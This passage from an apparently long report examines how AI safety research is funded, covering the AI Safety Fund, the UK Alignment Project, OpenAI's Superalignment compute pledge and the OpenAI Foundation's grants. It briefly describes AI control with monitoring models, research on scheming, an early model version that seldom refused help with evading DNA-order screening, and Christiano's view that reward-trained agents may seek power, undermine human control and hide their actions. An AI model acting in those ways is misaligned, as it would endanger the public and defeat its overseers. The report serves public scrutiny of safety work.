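Scores have risen considerably since then. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and recorded a score of 52.0%, higher than any of the experts who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore them all. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61% (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Astra scored about the same when SecureBio ran a newer version of the test that leaves models fewer shortcuts, which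 suggests that it was not simply exploiting the way the questions are written.

The figure for Astra measures the model's knowledge, and a member of the public would get less help from the model. OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for that part of the assessment, and SecureBio excluded any question the model refused to answer.

Even without filters, a high score does not show that a novice could make a dangerous virus. The test covers standard virology methods, and a person with good advice still has to obtain the materials and do the work by hand. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one developer's account of its own model, likewise describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

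The Forum is paying for a separate study of that gap with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Novices attempt a multistep laboratory procedure at biosafety level 2, the level for agents of moderate hazard. One group can use a leading AI model and the other has only the internet, so a difference in their success rates would show how much the model helps. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results and decides when to publish them.

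The test is also becoming less informative as models improve. Experts wrote the answer key, so once a model outscores all of them, it is hard to tell whether a mismatch is the model's mistake or theirs. SecureBio noticed in 2025 that models' answers consistently differed from the key on a few questions.

AI companies have nonetheless used the work. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in documents about their models or risk management. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* credits the virology paper with leading xAI to add safeguards. The grant was probably for a few hundred thousand dollars, and its effect on how companies handle one kind of catastrophic misuse is substantial for that amount.

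### An industry body in charge of independent research

Since the change of administrator in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum has managed a fund that exists partly to have outsiders evaluate its own members' models. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) calls it "an industry-supported non-profit", and its members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. This arrangement could bias what gets funded even if nobody at the Forum rejects a hostile proposal, because the companies that staff talk to every day might shape which questions they find urgent.

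Companies had some influence under Meridian as well. From the start, the fund had an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies, and experienced grantmakers. The launch announcement does not specify whether the company experts would see or score individual proposals. NSF was stricter in its fairness programme, where it did not let Amazon see any proposals.

Meridian was a separate institution and published a fair amount about its rules. Its calls for proposals listed the judging criteria, including feasibility, technical qualifications and a plan for getting criticism from other researchers. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. In both the biosecurity call and the agents call, Meridian described the fund as independent of its donors and promised that criticism of the donors would not disqualify a proposal.

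It is unclear how far those rules governed the December 2025 awards. Meridian was still in charge when applications closed and had more than four months to review them before it announced its closure, so its reviewers may have made most of the selections. The Forum described the process only as "rigorous" and did not name the reviewers or say who made the final decision.

The results offer some reassurance about the donors' influence. In the virology test, the donors' own models outperformed most specialists at work that could help someone misuse a virus. SecureBio published this finding even though it was awkward for the donors, and recommended that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm. Apollo's work on scheming could also embarrass these companies.

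But developers also need tests of dangerous capabilities, and SecureBio now licenses its evaluations to several of them, so it has more than one reason to stay on good terms with the industry. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it can still be critical. SecureBio disclosed that an early version of the model, with the outer filters off, had refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The public learned of the problem after OpenAI had fixed it, which is sensible for a security flaw but also benefits the company.

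The objection is stronger for the remaining money, because Meridian wrote the earlier calls but the Forum itself will decide what counts as an urgent bottleneck. The Forum has also not promised another open competition. Narrow projects can be a good use of a small remainder, and the Forum's staff probably know which tests developers lack, but they are less able to notice questions that developers would rather avoid. The Forum could easily answer much of this criticism by naming its reviewers, publishing the size of each grant and repeating Meridian's promise to applicants who criticise the donors.

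## The Alignment Project, funded by governments and AI companies

The Alignment Project funds research into keeping advanced AI systems under human control. AISI (formerly the AI Safety Institute), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched it on 30 July 2025. Its sixteen current backers, counting AISI, include four technology companies, government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities and investors. AISI runs the competition for grants, so a public body acts as an intermediary between the companies and the researchers, much as NSF did in Amazon's fairness programme.

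### Where the money comes from

The fund began with a little over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AISI offered at launch grants of up to £1 million, Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud computing credits worth up to £5 million in total, and venture capital for start-ups in return for a share of the company. Universities and nonprofits could apply for the grants.

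AISI soon had more good proposals than it could afford. In November 2025 its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, appealed for donors on social media, writing that about 100 of the more than 800 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short (Irving, 2025). In February 2026 AISI announced several new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) made up nearly half of the increase.

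| Company | Joined | Form of support | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing resources | Not stated |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Grant | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

The UK government's February announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, mentions only "additional support from Microsoft and others". LatestLY's *Anthropic Joins UK AI Security Institute’s Alignment Project To Contribute Compute Resources* (2025) quotes a post in which Anthropic described its contribution as computing resources. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also lists Anthropic and AWS as suppliers of computing power.

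OpenAI alone gave 21% of the £27 million. It is unclear whether that total includes Amazon's credits. If it counts them at full value, OpenAI and Amazon together account for £10.6 million, or 39%, excluding Microsoft and Anthropic. Companies therefore supplied at least a fifth of the fund, and quite possibly more than two-fifths.

### Applications and awards

AISI received at least 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects in eight countries. At most 7.5% of all applications succeeded, compared with 59% of those shortlisted, so AISI made most of its rejections at the first stage. It scheduled one week for that stage, from the deadline on 10 September to the results on 17 September. First-stage applications were limited to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned work and 200 on the budget.

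The £27 million is divided among 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each, which is about a third more than the average grant from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. If the total includes all of Amazon's credits, the average in cash is closer to £367,000. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 average projects.

These figures are for awards, which are paid out gradually. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A small nonprofit may struggle to cover a month's salaries before the money arrives, though a large university can do so easily. AISI expected most projects to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. Many must still be running, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results.

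### Two questions that define the scope

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges, and every project has to address at least one of them:

1. How can people prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems try to take them?
2. How can developers design AI systems that do not try to take such actions in the first place?

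AI control is the attempt to restrain an AI system that may be hostile. Researchers assume that the system's training may have gone wrong and look for safeguards that would work anyway, such as a second model that checks each action before it takes effect. Developers can use such safeguards without knowing a model's real goals, but the safeguards may fail against a system much more capable than its monitors. A system that never attempts a dangerous action would need less guarding, but it is hard to establish that it never will, including in situations its developers could not test.

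This scope is narrower than that of the other programmes described so far. The Alignment Project is for risks from misaligned systems, so a study of biased lending would be a poor fit. SecureBio's virology test would also be a poor fit, because the danger there comes from the person using the model. AISI accepted proposals on privacy or software security only if they were linked to those larger risks.

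AISI listed the research problems by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that a mathematician or psychologist could find a suitable one without first learning the alignment literature. AISI acknowledged in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that many of the problems concern scalable oversight, especially debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone can still tell which side is wrong once its opponent has pointed out the flaws. Irving has worked on the theory of debate. AISI said some topics were more detailed because its staff and collaborators had focused on them, and it encouraged proposals on anything else that addressed the two questions.

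### Some of the funded projects

Ben Van Roy of Stanford University is working on a mathematical theory of misalignment. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes his planned model as a general account of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. Researchers could use such a model to study which conditions make this outcome likely before anyone builds the system. Its value will depend on how well its assumptions match the way developers train AI.

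Van Roy is also part of a project, led by the Stanford statistician John Duchi, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Developers often train models on human ratings, and a person may give a higher rating to a flattering answer than to a true one. The project overlaps with cognitive science, another field AISI funded, because it depends on how people's stated choices relate to what they want.

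Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, want to make the learning process more predictable. Training relies on an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. Many different sets of weights can give similarly low errors, and it is hard to predict which set today's optimisers will find. The resulting model might have learned the intended task or only a shortcut.

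Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. An ordinary optimiser behaves like a ball that rolls downhill and settles in whichever hollow it reaches, while theirs keeps moving as if there were no friction. Its movements follow a known probability distribution, so researchers could, in principle, estimate where training is likely to end up and adjust the odds. The project will test the method at larger scale and examine whether it can steer training toward aligned solutions when misaligned ones are simpler. It will also test whether a related change makes training faster and models better, which would be just as useful to a company with no interest in alignment.

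LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. Of these projects, it is the closest to interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. One part of the system tracks where each piece of web text came from and how trustworthy it is. This is meant to make the model treat each sentence as a claim by a particular source, so that it learns facts without absorbing people's bad habits. A second part splits reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible to reduce the risk that it deceives anyone. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can read their reasoning, but this helps only if the reasoning matches what the system is actually computing.

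The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are also involved. They study mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired result. A well-designed auction, for example, can make honest bidding the best strategy. They are applying the theory to AI systems whose behaviour adapts to users over time. They are also studying how to choose what a system remembers, because developers can make an AI system forget, which employers cannot do to their staff. An inspector could, for example, give a system the same opportunity to misbehave many times without it learning from earlier tests.

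### OpenAI's reasons for paying outsiders

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that companies like OpenAI are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. Theoretical and speculative ideas may not fit any company's plans. OpenAI also concedes that today's dominant methods might not scale to more capable systems. If they do not, the most valuable research will be work that never depended on them, and OpenAI wants people outside the company to be doing that work already.

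Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI, has come to a similar view. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was leaving the institute, he says he was wrong to believe that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He argues that companies' safety teams keep to a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because they favour work that only they can do and partly because of groupthink. He is well informed, but he also had a stake in the argument because he was about to start an independent research organisation.

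Independence also makes it easier for researchers to raise the alarm, a benefit OpenAI does not mention. Irving and the co-founders of his new nonprofit, Resolution, chose not to join an AI company partly because they may find only obstacles to alignment, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". A company can reasonably value new ideas from outside researchers and still be uncomfortable with them raising the alarm.

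### OpenAI's promise not to influence selection

OpenAI also promises that its money will not influence the fund's selection process. Readers can use AISI's published procedure to judge how credible that promise is.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called research sponsors, first reviewed the short applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an application had to pass on all five. Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor. A separate panel assessed the final versions without the sponsors, who might have favoured proposals they had helped to write. A selection board made the decisions.

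OpenAI joined too late to affect most of the selection process. AISI had written the call, closed applications and identified the strongest hundred or so proposals before Irving appealed for money in November. OpenAI says its grant pays for more of the projects that AISI had already vetted, which would leave it little opportunity to favour its own interests.

The rules would have allowed OpenAI a larger role, however. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *How to apply* both allow each funder in the coalition to review applications and score them by its own criteria before the final decisions. NSF gave Amazon no such right. OpenAI wrote that its funding would not influence "the existing process", but that process includes the funders' right to score applications. The timing makes OpenAI's promise believable, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI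 or AISI had added that nobody from the company scored an application.

Some funders backed particular projects. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reports that a programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, funded projects by two Amii researchers. The two were among four Canadian researchers chosen. The £27 million is therefore not all pooled, and at least some grants can be traced to a donor. OpenAI's money goes through Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps to administer it, and OpenAI's announcement does not link it to any project.

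The fund also has seven expert advisers, who guide its direction and research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Kolter was an adviser from the launch, more than six months before OpenAI became a funder. The published procedure gives the advisers no vote on grants. Any influence they have is over which questions the fund treats as important, the kind of influence that worried Benkler about Amazon. The list of research problems shows little sign of company influence, since its emphasis on debate reflects the interests of AISI's staff.

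Bengio's position is more awkward than Kolter's, because he is an adviser and his nonprofit, LawZero, received a grant. Schmidt Sciences (2025), one of the fund's philanthropic backers, had also supported both men's research. Alignment is a small field, and a fund that excluded everyone with such connections would lose many of the best-qualified people. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Its announcement states that Bengio founded LawZero but does not explain how AISI handled this conflict.

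When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI said this would vary by project and funder, and that start-ups that took venture capital would likely face extra limits. AISI's own grant agreement is standard, but other funders may set different terms. A researcher paid from a company's contribution would need to read the agreement to find out whether the company can see or delay a paper. Recipients own what they invent but give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others.

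### The missing second round

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer. By August, however, its web page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer further academic grants.

AISI gave no reason, but money may be part of the explanation. According to the same page, the first round awarded over £27 million, the entire announced total. A second round would therefore have needed new contributions, and the first had already required an emergency appeal.

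AISI had also lost many of the people who ran the fund. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from its alignment team were joining others to found a nonprofit, then called Sequent and now Resolution. (Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, co-founded Anthropic.) The founders include Irving and two other members of the team, and more of their colleagues followed. Irving gave family reasons for leaving AISI and remained an adviser to it. Running a competition with 800 applicants requires experienced reviewers, so the departures would have made a summer round difficult even if the money had been available. Neither AISI nor Resolution has connected the two events.

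The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still works on alignment. Its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* lists a post in its alignment group to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. But AISI does not appear to have announced a successor to the fund. Its older Challenge Fund, described in AISI's *Grants*, offered at most £200,000 per project and also covered cyberattacks and misuse. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round, but for now they have no obvious place to submit them.

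Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant worth more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million, from the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Resolution intends to spend the money mainly on its own staff and on automating research. It may later fund other organisations but has not promised to, and its founders admit that they may compete with smaller groups for the same experienced researchers.

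## OpenAI's pledges, from computing power to the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project was small compared with two other pledges, one by OpenAI to its own alignment researchers and one in 2025 by the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI made the first in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could steer a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than any person. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had run the company's earlier alignment team.

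OpenAI was unusually direct about the danger. As Fortune (2024) recalls, the company described superintelligence as a possible existential risk, because such a system might try to kill or enslave people, and admitted that it had no way to stop one from going rogue. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the industry's word for computing power, which mostly means time on specialised chips.)

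### What the 20% covered

The words "secured to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had arranged by July 2023. If that was 10,000 chips, alignment research would get the use of 2,000. If OpenAI later had 100,000 chips, it could keep its promise by giving alignment research only 2% of them. Some readers at the time expected a fifth of everything OpenAI would have until 2027, but the promise covered that only if the company had already arranged its whole supply for those years.

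Later press accounts often overstated the promise. Quartz described it as 20% of OpenAI's computing power over four years, and Tech Brew as a fifth of the company's computing power. Both left out the words "secured to date".

The promise was still large by the standards of 2023. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Experiments on large models need many chips, which a company's product teams also want.

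The wording also left open when OpenAI would supply the computing power and which teams' use of it would count. OpenAI set no yearly minimum, so it could supply little at first and more later. It promised the computing power to the effort as a whole and said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so chips that other teams used for alignment research could count toward the 20%.

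### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised. According to Quartz, the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew in April 2026, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

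Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have spoken to both the *New Yorker* and *Fortune*. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X under his own name that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that the research had become harder and harder to do.

The *New Yorker*'s figure of 1% to 2% would be compatible with the pledge if OpenAI's supply had grown tenfold, as in the example above, so it would not prove a breach by itself. But the supply probably did not grow that much in the team's ten months, and the figure and the refused requests together suggest that the team received far less than its leaders had expected.

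Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into the company's wider research. Leike ended his posts by urging OpenAI's employees to treat what they were building with the seriousness it deserved, and told them he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise. It may already have done so, because a fifth of its 2023 supply is probably a small amount for the company now. That would satisfy the wording, but too late for the team that needed the chips. Outsiders could check only if OpenAI published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much alignment research has used since. A company's promise to its own staff is harder to verify than a grant to a university, because only employees know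 whether the resources arrived and they have reason to keep quiet, while a university is free to complain.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since sounded less committed to this kind of research. He told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

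In December 2023, while the team still existed, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers. Eric Schmidt, who also donated to the AI Safety Fund, provided part of the money. University laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the February deadline.

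The topics followed the team's own research plan. One was weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a weak supervisor can train a much stronger system to perform above the supervisor's own level. People would be the weak supervisors of a superintelligent system, but nobody has such a system to experiment on, so OpenAI's researchers used a small model in place of the person. In a paper released with the grants, they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. With one adjustment to the training method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was well above its supervisor but below its own best. The result was encouraging, but a model's mistakes may differ from a person's, and the experiment did not involve a system trying to mislead its supervisor.

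OpenAI also invited work on interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty, resistance to attack, and whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reaches its answers. All of these bear on loss of control, so the Fast Grants addressed existential risk more directly than most of the AI Safety Fund's later awards. The two programs had budgets of about the same size.

At the sizes OpenAI offered, $10 million would pay for between five and 100 grants. OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of recipients and amounts, so it is hard to tell how much went to each topic. The team broke up about three months after applications closed, and the people who had chosen the topics were no longer there to use the results.

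OpenAI returned to this kind of funding in April 2026 with a fellowship for outside safety researchers. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes it as part of a wider trend among large AI developers, several of which now fund fellowships, residencies and university partnerships.

### A charity whose wealth is shares in the company

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made much larger promises. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and created a for-profit business in 2019. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports from the nonprofit's tax filings that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million.

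Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, warned Beaty against judging the nonprofit by its tax forms alone. He thinks whether OpenAI's products serve humanity matters as much as what the nonprofit does with its money. That is a fair point about a charity that controls a company, but outsiders can count the grants and can't count the products' benefit to humanity.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after negotiating with regulators. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The foundation kept control of the company and received a stake in it that OpenAI valued at $130 billion, more than the assets of the Gates Foundation.

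Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time. But in June 2026 all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also had a vote on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who also advises the Alignment Project. He attends the company's board meetings without a vote and chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which examines new models and can hold up a release or order changes to it. The foundation is supposed to hold the company to its mission, but because the two boards overlap so much, its directors are mostly supervising themselves.

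At the end of 2025, the foundation held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That year it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

That ratio is a little unfair, because the foundation had held its new stake for only two months and cannot easily sell shares in a private company. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, without settling on a date. A listing would make it easier for the foundation to raise cash.

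### From $25 billion to actual grants

The foundation announced its largest commitment, $25 billion, along with the reorganisation. The money is for curing diseases and for AI resilience, the foundation's term for society's ability to cope with the risks of AI. Newsday noted in December 2025 that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. The foundation also did not announce how it would divide the sum between the two areas.

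In March 2026 the foundation's chair set out a plan to put at least $1 billion over the next year into life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Some of this counts toward the $25 billion, so the two figures cannot be added together.

The foundation has since announced parts of the total. In April it committed $100 million to research on Alzheimer's disease, and in September it added more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen 2026, *Public Data for Health*). One recipient, OpenADMET, will build open data for predicting how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. Another, CTD Commons, will try to obtain and publish the records of failed drug programmes, which companies usually keep private.

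The People-First AI Fund has given money to community groups in two rounds. The first gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The second gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Recipients include legal aid offices, local newsrooms and a jazz workshop in Nashville that plans to make its concert archive searchable. They may spend the money as they choose and need not use OpenAI's products. The grants may do a lot of good, but they do not fund AI safety research.

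The next table lists the sums announced since the reorganisation. Jobs and the economy have a separate row because the foundation runs that work as its own programme.

| Programme | Sum announced | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Initial commitment, announced in June 2026 |
| Life sciences and health | Over $225 million | Two sets of grants; the foundation has described some recipients |
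| AI resilience, including model safety | Over $130 million | Grants nearly final in June 2026; the announcement named no recipients |
| Community groups | $100 million | Awarded in two rounds |

Together these come to about $705 million, of which AI resilience accounts for $130 million, or 18%. The foundation has not said how much of the $130 million is for model safety, one of the resilience programme's four areas. If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $32 million, or 5% of the $705 million. Its share could not exceed 18%. These percentages leave out a few smaller initiatives, on subjects such as forecasts for farmers and city services.

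The foundation may have approved grants that it has not announced, and some of them could be for model safety. *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief second-hand report of 4 December 2026 on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It attributes both figures to the foundation's latest tax filing, but that filing covers 2025, so they more likely came from the foundation itself. If they are right, the foundation has met its target for the year early, at least in approvals. It has announced about $665 million since March, so roughly a third of the approved money would be for grants that the table does not include.

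The community fund's $40.5 million made up nearly all of the $41 million that the foundation gave away in 2025, which left almost nothing for research on AI's dangers.

### What "AI resilience" includes

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the foundation to run the resilience programme. In June 2026 he set out its plans (Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*) and listed four areas for its first grants:

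- Biological resilience is meant to help prevent engineered pandemics. The programme favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks.
- Cyber-resilience concentrates on important organisations that cannot afford the AI defences that large companies buy for themselves. It also covers new security problems that far more capable AI may bring.
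- Model safety is about keeping people in control of AI systems. It includes independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to verify that companies are using them safely, and alignment research.
- The fourth area is research on how AI affects young people's relationships, learning and development.

Zaremba said the foundation had chosen subjects where the risks are large and near, and where early work can have an immediate effect. Cybersecurity was a late addition, since Taylor had not listed it in March.

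He also wrote that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. The foundation still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle". OpenAI had said something similar that February when it announced its grant to the Alignment Project. It listed "AI resilience" among the things it considered essential because nobody can predict exactly how AI will develop.

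There is a good argument for this view. A perfectly aligned model does what its user intends, so it could help someone make a pathogen. Stopping that person takes measures other than alignment, such as controls on laboratory supplies or better detection of outbreaks. Some of these would also help against a natural epidemic, or against an AI system that had escaped control and was trying to cause one.

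Zaremba supports his case with the history of fire and electricity. After cities burned, people introduced fire brigades, hydrants and building codes. Early wiring killed workers and bystanders until insulation, circuit breakers and independent testing made it safe. The comparison works well for harms that societies can survive and learn from, which includes most cyberattacks and perhaps most pandemics. It is weaker for permanent loss of control, because people would have no chance to write better rules after the first disaster. Zaremba recognises part of this difficulty when he observes that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, while societies have only years to build resilience to AI.

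The foundation's programme covers many more dangers than the 2023 promise did and focuses less on the one OpenAI once considered the gravest. It also pays outsiders, who can keep working if OpenAI reorganises its research again.

### Slow progress on model safety

Zaremba wrote in June that the foundation would soon name the recipients of its $130 million. Inside Philanthropy confirmed that month that the foundation had not yet paid the grants. In October the foundation still linked to Zaremba's June essay as its latest news on resilience. The ten most recent announcements it listed in early November covered health data, farming, voice technology, community grants and new board members, but not resilience grants.

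The foundation may have paid some of these grants without announcing them, and an organisation that works on biosecurity or cyberdefence can have good reasons to avoid publicity. But those reasons apply less to research on alignment or on children, and the foundation has named the recipients of other grants, including all 163 nonprofits in its second community round.

A lack of staff may explain part of the delay. The OpenAI Foundation's August 2026 job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, sought a "founding grantmaker" at a salary of $220,000 to $300,000. The foundation was therefore close to finalising its first resilience grants before it had filled that post. The new officer would look for promising projects, find people to start new organisations, and send recommendations to the board. The subjects include independent testing, interpretability, alignment and control, and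 overlap heavily with those of the Alignment Project and the Fast Grants. Grantees would also get what the foundation calls AI resources, presumably computing power or access to models.

The board's role creates a conflict of interest. Directors who oversee OpenAI's business would vote on money for organisations that test OpenAI's models, and a damaging result could reduce the value of the foundation's shares in the company. NSF avoided this problem in the fairness programme by keeping Amazon out of the selection. The OpenAI Foundation could similarly let an outside panel make the final decision on grants for independent evaluation.

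### Christiano's warning on joining the board

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He considers loss of control an urgent danger. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, and explained his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these numbers roughly express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model. He also thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

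His argument has two parts, the first of which is about speed. OpenAI has predicted that AI could fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then design better automated researchers. If that loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, he expects six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the roughly nine years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligent systems.

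The second part is about the goals those systems would have. Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible. An agent trained this way may come to pursue goals that are merely correlated with reward, and may then seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done. Researchers have long considered this possible in theory, and Christiano believes that recent incidents show it is also a practical problem. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, in which case most people could die.

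Much depends on the feedback loop, but Christiano calls the evidence for it very uncertain. If computing power is the bottleneck, developers will have more time to find and correct problems. His second point depends less on speed, because an agent that hides its behaviour is dangerous even if progress is slow.

Christiano does not discuss the foundation's grants. The remedies he lists are mostly things that developers must do themselves: improve their safeguards, slow down if necessary, share evidence about risks and agree on common standards. He also wants coordination within and between countries. Outside research could support some of this, for instance by checking the evidence that companies publish, but it cannot make a company slow down. The foundation's pace looks slow against his three-year horizon, since the foundation was still advertising for its first model safety grantmaker a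 few weeks before he joined.

His arrival is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices, and asked people to judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, outsiders will have little evidence for judging the foundation's model safety programme until it names its grantees and they publish.

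### Two million dollars for research on children

OpenAI itself, not the foundation, made a much smaller pledge in November 2026. After signing a charter on AI and children at the Paris Peace Forum, it promised $2 million to a research network of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. The network will develop tools for measuring how AI helps and harms young people.

The charter has better rules on publication than most of the programmes described so far. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, can withhold approval from most papers that its credits support. The rule about negative results is especially useful because OpenAI has a commercial interest in the findings. Many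 young people use its products, and the company is lobbying for laws that would protect them while preserving their access to AI.

OpenAI's announcement does not specify who will choose the projects or over what period the money will be paid. The research also has little to do with existential risk. But the publication rule is not specific to children, so the foundation could adopt it for the organisations it pays to test OpenAI's models.

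## Anthropic's research funds and its pledge of shares

Dario Amodei and six colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the company has promised hundreds of millions of dollars to named programmes, and it has pledged shares worth far more. Its largest programme for outside researchers is about jobs. Anthropic also supports outside alignment research, partly through the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, but the sums are either much smaller or unpublished.

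### $200 million for research on jobs

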